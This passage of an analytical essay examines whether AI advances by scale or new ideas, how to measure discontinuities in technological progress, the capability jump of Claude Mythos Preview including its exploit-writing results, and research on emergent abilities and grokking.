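The threefold figure is very uncertain, however. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho found that published estimates for this first, text-predicting stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess for all stages together is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. At tenfold, the share of progress due to better methods rises to about 64 per cent. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for models that caught up with earlier ones between 2023 and 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate: the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, at predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.6-fold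 a year.

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, and partly because the statistical methods rest on doubtful assumptions. Ho's earlier work, for example, assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

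### Ideas that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested particular inventions more directly, by training models with and without them. They started from the LSTM, the usual language network before 2017, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which replaced it, can compare each fragment of text directly with all the earlier ones. They also tested later refinements to the transformer one at a time.

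Most of the refinements each saved less than half the computation, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's, would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so most of that gain seemed to be unexplained.

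The transformer's advantage turned out to grow with scale. Suppose that the reducible error is $k_T C^{-\alpha}$ for a transformer and $k_L C^{-\beta}$ for an LSTM. To match a transformer trained with computation $C$, the LSTM needs some larger amount $C'$ for which $k_L C'^{-\beta} = k_T C^{-\alpha}$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{k_L}{k_T}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

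If the two exponents are equal, the ratio is the same at every scale. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the ratio rises with $C$. In their experiments, the gap was 7.9-fold at a reducible error of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate gains of 352-fold from the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction, and 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, or about 3,360-fold altogether. On a log scale, the move to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of that total.

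This makes the question of scale versus ideas partly ill-posed. If nobody had improved the transformer after 2018 and companies had simply trained larger ones, the gap between those transformers and LSTMs trained with the same amount of compute would still have widened every year. That widening would have counted as algorithmic progress under the usual method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of one sequence of recent models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

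The experiments have serious limits. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and Ho objects that the figures for 2023 require "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test data or anything invented after 2023. Genewein and colleagues, citing other work, credit many small improvements that add up rather than a few breakthroughs. I put more weight on the experiments because they measured what happens when several small improvements are combined, and the total was disappointing. But they can't rule out that many useful changes went untested.

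The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, is famous for training models with less computation, but it still needed a lot to benefit from its ideas. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train a large model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the inventions that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale.

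Cunningham and colleagues show what could follow if chips stopped arriving. If $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training computation, the usual assumption is that capability equals $A \times T$, so better algorithms can make up for any shortage. They offer an extreme alternative:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Under this formula, better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$, after which capability stays at $T^2$ until someone buys more computation. Real systems are presumably somewhere between the two. Researchers may also have found so many ideas that need scale because they expected to have it, and they might look for other kinds if computation were scarce. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that ideas that need scale can support an argument for or against an intelligence explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

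### Data and checkable tasks

Better data is the other large part of what people call algorithmic progress. Companies filter the text they train on, pay experts to write more, and have strong models produce examples for weaker ones. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the larger BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training computation. Ho thinks data explains a good deal of recent progress, because models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation.

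Byrnes tried to break down the fall in training cost in one well-documented case. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. He checked only that these numbers were plausible, so they shouldn't be relied on, but data is the largest factor in his split.

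Data also complicates the Bitter Lesson. Sutton wanted AI that can discover as people do, not AI that contains what people have discovered. But a language model starts by absorbing an enormous amount of what people have discovered, and companies now pay people by the hour to supply more. Human knowledge has returned through the training data, and in this form it helps models benefit from more computation instead of hindering them.

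Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is closer to what Sutton had in mind, because a model can find solutions that were not in its training text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which depends heavily on this kind of training, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in the computation used for predicting text, though such models cost substantially more to run. Larger budgets made this training more useful, but it was also a new idea that adding layers to GPT-2 would not have produced.

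Gundlach and colleagues estimate that an LSTM trained with 2023 levels of compute would have performed no better than a modern transformer trained with 1/3,360 as much. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so the better methods gave as much improvement as nearly six years of that growth. Scale contributed a great deal to progress, and nobody needed a theory of intelligence, but premise 1 is too strong if it means that people could have made the same progress without improving the methods.

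### Byrnes and the simple core

All of this progress happened within one broad approach. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that this approach will never lead to superintelligence, but that a different one could, shockingly fast ("foom" is slang for such a takeoff). Most researchers who think language models will become superintelligent expect smooth progress. Byrnes instead expects language models to remain useful tools, while someone eventually discovers what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

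His evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly similar wiring, and he thinks it is more or less one general learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain design developed farming, science and rockets. People can also get better at operating a new kind of robot by remote control after a few hours of practice, without any genetic change.

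Byrnes expects a sudden jump because he thinks little work would remain once the new approach worked at all. Language models became impressive early because they imitate human writing, but he expects imitation to stop bringing improvement near the limit of what people already know. An AI that learned more like a brain would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch by playing itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person was hard, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more work. Byrnes therefore guesses that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025.

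He also guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such a system to human level. Such systems would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and might do so within a week, in a single training run.

None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

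Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In *AI 2027*, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AIs that do research increase the effort even faster. In Byrnes's version, recalcitrance is low, so a few people making an ordinary effort would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. AI might well speed up the final stage of development, but by then the system would already be good at research because it was good at everything.

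### How strong the argument is

The case for a sudden jump assumes that a half-finished version of the cortex's learning method would be useless. The cortex is evidence only that some physical system can learn this well. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet took many years of research. The same commenter suggests that people could combine a new method with language models, which would make the transition smoother. Another commenter notes that several rival designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, and infers that most gains come from scale. Someone else replies that the whole family of designs might share a limit, which is what Byrnes would expect.

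Byrnes answers that anyone who expects a smooth transition must name the bottleneck that would slow it down. The bottleneck would have to let the new approach do impressive things, yet keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. The challenge is reasonable, but his failure to think of a bottleneck is weak evidence that none exists, because people are often bad at foreseeing what will go wrong with a machine nobody has built.

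In his 2026 essay, he looks for support in the history of language models. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than tenfold. If so, people fairly quickly got close to the best they could do with the transformer, and might do the same with its successor. He admits that this is a "big 'if'" and that the analogy is not very strong.

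I think the same history also counts against Byrnes. The transformer was the biggest single idea of the period, and it did not cause a sudden jump, because much of its advantage appeared only as companies spent more on computation. Byrnes would reply that his algorithm needs hardly any computation, so its full advantage would be available at once. The disagreement then depends on whether he is right that the algorithm could run on a graphics card. He bases that estimate on his views about which computations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

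The claim that imitation limits language models to existing human knowledge has not held up well. Reinforcement learning has already taken them beyond that knowledge in mathematics, where software can check the answers. Byrnes sets a harder test, in which an AI must found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Software can't quickly check performance on that task, and success at proofs is only modest evidence that an AI could do it.

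### Two separate disputes

Whether AI advances by scale or by a discovery about intelligence is a different question from whether it advances gradually or suddenly. People have defended all four combinations.

| | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly by scaling up and refining known methods | Christiano | Kokotajlo and co-authors |
| By discovering how intelligence works | Allen and Greaves | Byrnes; Yudkowsky in 2008 |

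The table simplifies their views. The gradual change Christiano expects is still very fast, while Allen and Greaves expected decades of slow work. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also expect AI researchers to supply a great many new ideas. Yudkowsky used to expect real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry, but now thinks companies could grow a superintelligence without understanding it.

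People listed next to each other in the table can share premises and reach opposite conclusions. Byrnes agrees with a view he loosely associates with Christiano, that once people find a way to do something in machine learning, they soon get close to the best results their data and hardware allow. Christiano concludes that a large untapped improvement is unlikely, so change should be smooth, while Byrnes concludes that the next approach will reach its full strength almost as soon as it works.

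Different evidence would also count against each scenario. If the supply of new chips stopped, the explosion in *AI 2027* might stall, especially if the best ideas keep needing more computation. The one Byrnes describes would still happen, because tens of thousands of people already own enough hardware for it. A smooth rise in the abilities of language models is some evidence against a sudden jump from scaling, but it is almost no evidence about an algorithm that nobody has found.

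## What counts as a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend on some stated measure. People use the word "sudden" both for such jumps and for very fast improvement without one. For example, a rocket goes from standing still to thousands of miles an hour in a few minutes, yet anyone who logs its speed every second can predict the next reading fairly well. At a discontinuity, that prediction would be much too low. Christiano and Byrnes both expect AI to improve extremely fast, but only Byrnes expects a discontinuity.

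The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines a discontinuity as a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a sudden jump in either AI's capabilities or its rate of improvement. On this definition, growth that keeps accelerating along a single curve is continuous, however steep the curve gets.

### Counting jumps in years

To compare jumps in ships, explosives and AI, we need a common unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technological history that the research group kept updating until 2020, uses years of earlier progress. Suppose the last record was $y_0$ in year $t_0$, and records had been rising by $r$ a year. A new record of $y_1$ in year $t_1$ has then arrived early by

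$$d = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

years. If the last record was 600 units, progress had been running at two units a year, and five years later someone reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. For exponential trends the same formula works on the logarithms of the records.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything bigger "large". It also calls a jump "robust" if the researchers judge that it clearly falls outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

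The researchers picked trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so their results are a loose upper limit for similar technologies. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, spread over 20 of their 38 trends. In 68 cases, the earlier record was too patchy or irregular to establish the jump as a definite break. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all the progress.

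One of the ten was the atomic bomb. Over roughly a thousand years, people had raised the power of explosives from about half that of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were some 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of sending short messages. The cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

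The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. It was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, and the Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already fly at roughly the speed that record-breaking liners reached in 1909. These improvements didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly that far, and then they all affected it at once. Long-range missiles produced a similar jump in 1957, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean. Someone who had tracked the range and speed of rockets could have seen that jump coming.

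Jumps also tended to accompany lasting changes in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, and the record then climbed about 14 times as fast. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The researchers noticed this pattern on a quick look and didn't test it properly.

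Single features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while measures close to what a product is for averaged 0.3, though there were only six trends of the second kind. Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people credit with starting the current boom, was only a few years ahead of the trend in recognising images. Chess programs made one visible leap, of a little over five years, in 2007. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts is not convinced by any of the arguments for an unusually high chance of a large jump in AI, but considers the question open.

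Ten years of progress in a single jump is a very demanding threshold for AI today. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model would have to beat the previous best by about 140 points to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. So AI could go decades without a jump that AI Impacts would count, and still make jumps worth six months or a year of progress that leave governments and rival companies badly unprepared.

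### Christiano's test

The years-of-progress measure describes a single jump in a single metric. For takeoff as a whole, *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses world output. It defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and over a complete eight-year interval before it first doubles within two.

Even growth towards infinity can pass this test. Suppose world output is 1 unit eight years before some date, 2 units four years before, 4 units two years before and 8 units one year before, and keeps doubling each time the remaining time halves. Output would be infinite on that date. But the first four-year doubling ends with four years to go, and the first one-year doubling doesn't begin until two years to go, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, though "smooth" would be a better word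 for what the test detects.

Christiano's main argument for a slow takeoff is that it is easier to work out how to do something slightly worse than how to do it well. Someone will therefore build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI before anyone builds the better one. The worse version would still be enormously valuable, so companies would use it, and growth would already be very fast by the time the better one arrived. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

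*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why the pattern is so common. Most technologies combine many small inventions and work passably without some of them. Early guns, for example, were worse than crossbows in most ways. The arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it was slower and less accurate. Muskets and rifles followed. Each invention in them either worked or didn't, but guns as a whole improved fairly steadily.

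One weakness of Christiano's test is that world output depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. If companies kept their best systems for internal use, or customers took years to adopt them, AI's abilities could improve smoothly while world output barely moved and then shot up. Smooth progress in AI would then count as a fast takeoff under the test.

### When a part is missing

Christiano's argument fails if the earlier versions are nearly useless. Yudkowsky suggested in a 2008 passage, which the essay reproduces, that general intelligence may be like this, "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

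A toy calculation shows when this would matter. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1. If its performance is the average of the ten qualities, leaving out one part costs a tenth of the performance. If performance is the product,

$$P = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_{10}$$

then leaving out one part reduces it to zero. But a machine that has all ten parts at 90 per cent quality still performs at $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. So a slightly worse version can come first even when every part is essential, as long as people have crude forms of all the parts. A jump requires one of them to be absent altogether, or to work only above some threshold.

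Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a discontinuity, and the physics supports it. Below a critical mass the chain reaction dies out, so half a bomb's worth of uranium does not produce an explosion half as large. The essay gets a detail wrong when it claims that a Manhattan Project with enriched uranium but no way to calculate an implosion would have ended up with some mostly useless metal. The uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another and needed no implosion.

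A technology can also improve suddenly when hardly anyone is working on it, because a small team can then make several advances in quick succession. The essay attributes much of the Wright brothers' success to this. This explanation doesn't fit AI well now, because so many people and so much money are involved, but it could still apply to an approach that most of the industry ignores, as Byrnes expects.

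The remaining possibility is a missing part. An AI that speeds up research slightly should come before one that speeds it up a great deal, so recursive self-improvement, which people sometimes assume is the missing part, would build gradually. Self-improvement would begin with a jump only if the improvements eventually stopped below some threshold and continued just above it. Language models have been useful at many levels of ability, so anyone who expects their successors to jump needs to say what current models lack completely, rather than what they do badly.

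### The choice of measure

Whether progress looks smooth can depend on the scale. The Elo system, which rates chess players and chess programs, is logarithmic. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then, ignoring draws, the odds that $A$ beats $B$ are

$$\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

A chess program that gains 50 Elo points a year improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating an opponent of fixed strength grow exponentially, rising tenfold every eight years. The philosopher Toby Ord uses chess to make this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and finds it unclear which description is better. The program's chance of winning a single game follows a third pattern, rising from 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind to 50 per cent when the two are level and 91 per cent when it is 400 points ahead. Someone who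 watched only the results would see very little change for years, then a fairly rapid rise, then very little change again.

Ord's other example is reliability. An AI that improves from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliable gains less than one percentage point but runs ten times as long between mistakes. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so it could rise sharply while the underlying reliability improved only slightly from an already high level.

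Changing the scale does not create a discontinuity if the expected curve is converted to the new scale too. Suppose a program's strength, measured in odds, goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then jumps to 32 the next year. The exponential trend would have reached 32 a year later, so the program is one year early. In Elo, the same trend is a straight line, and the program is still one year early. But an analyst who expected the odds to keep rising by 4 a year, as they did in the last year before the jump, would have expected 32 only after six years and would call the program five years early.

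AI Impacts ran into this problem with the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858. The ship was about 400 years early compared with an exponential trend in the size of naval ships. However, their size had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which was heading for infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, depending on the measure of size, and no ship could have been much earlier. The hyperbolic trend did not continue, and shipbuilders took about 40 years to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

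The other difficulty is that the size of a discontinuity depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, because people had barely surpassed the pyramids in the previous four millennia. It was 54 years ahead when compared only with structures still standing at the time.

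### The arrival of reasoning models

Because so much depends on the assumed curve, it helps to test several. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight, from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fits each curve to the early data, checks how well the curve predicts the results of models from the next six months, then adds another data point and repeats the process. It does this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

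On the first three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast. A one-off jump puts AI ahead of the old trend by a fixed amount, but a line twice as steep adds an extra year of progress at the old rate every year, so the steeper slope matters far more over a few years.

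WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI can't say exactly how fast progress is now.

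The curves also don't show what caused the break. Within a few months, developers began doing much more reinforcement learning, giving models more computation while they worked on each question, and training them to write out long chains of reasoning. Still, these are plausible causes that people can test separately, and more scale was only part of what changed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its skill at hacking. Mythos Preview stood out from every earlier Claude model on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Anthropic calculates the AECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

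In the document it released with the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \approx 0.43 \text{ years} \approx 5 \text{ months}$$

That is about a twenty-fourth of what AI Impacts calls a moderate discontinuity. The estimate is also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model well. For the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave a margin of about four points either way. A similar margin here would put Mythos Preview about two to nine months ahead.

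Anthropic also tested whether the trend had become steeper. It split the record at each of the three previous frontier models and compared the slopes before and after. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the split. With the latest split, the later slope is based on only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so finishing Mythos Preview a few weeks later would have changed the result considerably.

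Later models make the high figure of 4.3 times the old rate hard to believe. At that rate, Anthropic's best score should have risen by about ten points in the two months before Mythos 5 came out in June. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 only modestly above Mythos Preview, and about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. It concluded that capability was improving at a roughly constant rate. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 to Mythos 5's 161.3, which is well within the margin of error. Anthropic saw no further change of slope, though it called the evidence inconclusive. The scores so far look more like a single jump worth about five months of progress, followed by improvement at roughly the old rate, than the start of a much steeper trend.

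There are several explanations for the step. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from AI, but it has kept the details secret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd says the step was most likely either a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz also favours model size as the explanation, because Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was almost exactly on the old trend line.

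If size explains the step, the step is compatible with a smooth scaling law. A scaling law relates a model's error to computation rather than time, so a company that suddenly trains a much larger model will move a long way along the curve in one release. It can't keep doing so unless its supply of chips grows just as quickly. Opus 5 complicates this explanation because it was the first model in the Opus line to score above the old trend. Perhaps better methods produced part of the gain, or Anthropic found a way to pass on some of the larger model's abilities to Opus 5.

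Mythos Preview may not have been ahead of the industry. Todd reports outside estimates that put it about on trend on Epoch's public index, and suspects that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other practical computer work. A commenter on the essay replied that the estimates were conversions of Anthropic's scores. In that case, the main difference between the two results is the comparison group. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, so its model could be well above the company's own trend while only catching up with the industry's. The public index has stayed close to its trend since then. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points more than GPT-5 had a little over a year earlier, which is close to the usual rate.

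In computer security, however, the jump was large. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 security benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. A general index can hide large differences between models, as a comparison Anthropic made in May shows. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Opus 4.7 had an AECI of 154.1 and Mythos Preview 158.3, a gap of less than four months of progress at the old rate. When Anthropic gave the models known crashes in part of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, Opus 4.7 produced a full working exploit in 1.2 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8 per cent.

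## Whether steady scaling produces sudden abilities

Claude Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of earlier models on a general index but far ahead of them at writing exploits. Researchers had noticed a similar contrast years before. The average error of language models falls smoothly as developers add computation, but scores on particular tests sometimes jump. Those jumps are much of the support for Premise 2 of the scaling argument, that the gains can arrive suddenly.

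### Jumps on particular tests

The best-known jump is in arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes ten small tests in which researchers gave several sizes of the model simple arithmetic problems in ordinary language. Scores rose sharply between the second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest, with 175 billion. On three-digit addition, according to figures that Krakauer and colleagues quote, a model with six billion parameters got 1 per cent of the answers right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the largest got 80 per cent.

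*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of such cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This definition describes how the ability changes with scale but doesn't explain why. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation did far better.

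Some techniques also helped only large models. Having a model write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to mathematical word problems only once the model had around 100 billion parameters. Extra training on written instructions made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, though other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore warned that better data or a better design can lower the scale at which an ability first appears.

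Their most interesting case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test without that change. More scale was enough, with computation increasing roughly tenfold between its middle and largest versions.

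### What all-or-nothing scoring does

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If the model gets credit only when every step is right, it succeeds with probability $p^{10}$, the same kind of product as for the machine with ten essential parts.

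| Success on each step | Steps right, on average | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the first model would score zero about nine times in ten, so it would seem to lack the ability.

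Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition became smooth improvements. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many such claims, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first. Finally, they took image-compressing networks whose error fell smoothly with size and made the ability to reproduce images seem to appear suddenly, by counting only the images that each network reproduced to within a fixed error.

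Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the right answers as they grew, while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers pointed out that this doesn't explain why the scores eventually rise sharply or predict the scale at which they will.

A rough calculation with the GPT-3 figures suggests that the scoring explains the sudden jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect, but not why arithmetic improved so much faster than the prediction of ordinary text. If every answer had three digits and mistakes were independent, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would mean getting about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of digits right. Accuracy per digit would then have risen by about 19 percentage points per doubling in model size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, with no sudden jump.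 But error per digit, measured like training error by the negative logarithm of the probability, would have fallen about elevenfold between the last two models. Computation grew about 13-fold between them, which under the scaling laws described earlier reduces the avoidable error on ordinary text by only a fifth to a third.

All-or-nothing scoring is also sometimes appropriate, since an exploit that fails at the last step is no use to an attacker. If a full Firefox exploit took ten equally hard steps, the rise in success from 1.2 to 70.8 per cent between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview would mean that success on each step rose from 64 to 97 per cent. Measuring the steps would have given more warning than counting finished exploits, but the danger would have risen just as fast. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure depends on what people care about, and they don't claim that language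 models can't have emergent abilities.

### Thresholds in training error

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English, on which scores jumped even with partial credit.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues give the most careful reply to Schaeffer and colleagues. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then plotted scores on 12 sets of questions against training error instead of model size. Models with the same error got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, no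 model did better than chance until its error fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually.

Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the models gave to the correct option, stayed at chance until the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Schaeffer and colleagues had used it to make jumps disappear in LaMDA, another Google model. In Du's models, the Brier score improved before the threshold. But a model that knows nothing can score 0.75 on a question with four options by giving each of them 25 per cent, while a confidently wrong model can score as badly as 2. The early improvement only brought the models closer to 0.75, so they had become less overconfident without learning any answers, which could be mistaken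 for gradual learning on a smooth curve.

Because error falls smoothly with size, a threshold in error implies a threshold in size. If the amount of text is fixed and error follows $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $N_0$ a fitted constant, a model reaches the threshold error $\eta$ when

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

If $\eta$ is below the irreducible error $L_\infty$, no increase in size will ever reach it.

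This is good evidence that scoring cannot explain every flat line. It is weaker evidence for sudden change, because the models' scores rose gradually once they had passed the threshold. People who have seen only the flat part could wrongly expect it to continue. The continuous measures also covered only the exam questions, not the word problems, where one mistake can make the result of a long calculation wrong. The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and how the developers split it into fragments, so it can't be applied to other companies' models. Du and colleagues add that larger models may have no further thresholds.

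### Sudden changes inside a network

Researchers have also watched abilities appear during training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on half of all possible equations in division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Within 1,000 training steps, the model got nearly all of these equations right. It showed almost no sign of solving the other half until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million steps to solve nearly all of them. The researchers called this delayed improvement "grokking".

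Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, showing it 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The network learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, it combines the two rotations, and it scores each possible answer $c$ with terms of the form

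$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The network uses five frequencies (values of $k$), and adding their waves makes the correct answer stand out. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed those five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

They could then measure how much of the rotation method the network had built at each stage of training. The network first memorised the examples. It then gradually built the rotation method, while its scores on unseen sums stayed low. Finally, weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers. Scores on unseen sums rose sharply only during this last stage, after about 10,000 passes through the examples, when the rotation method was already in place.

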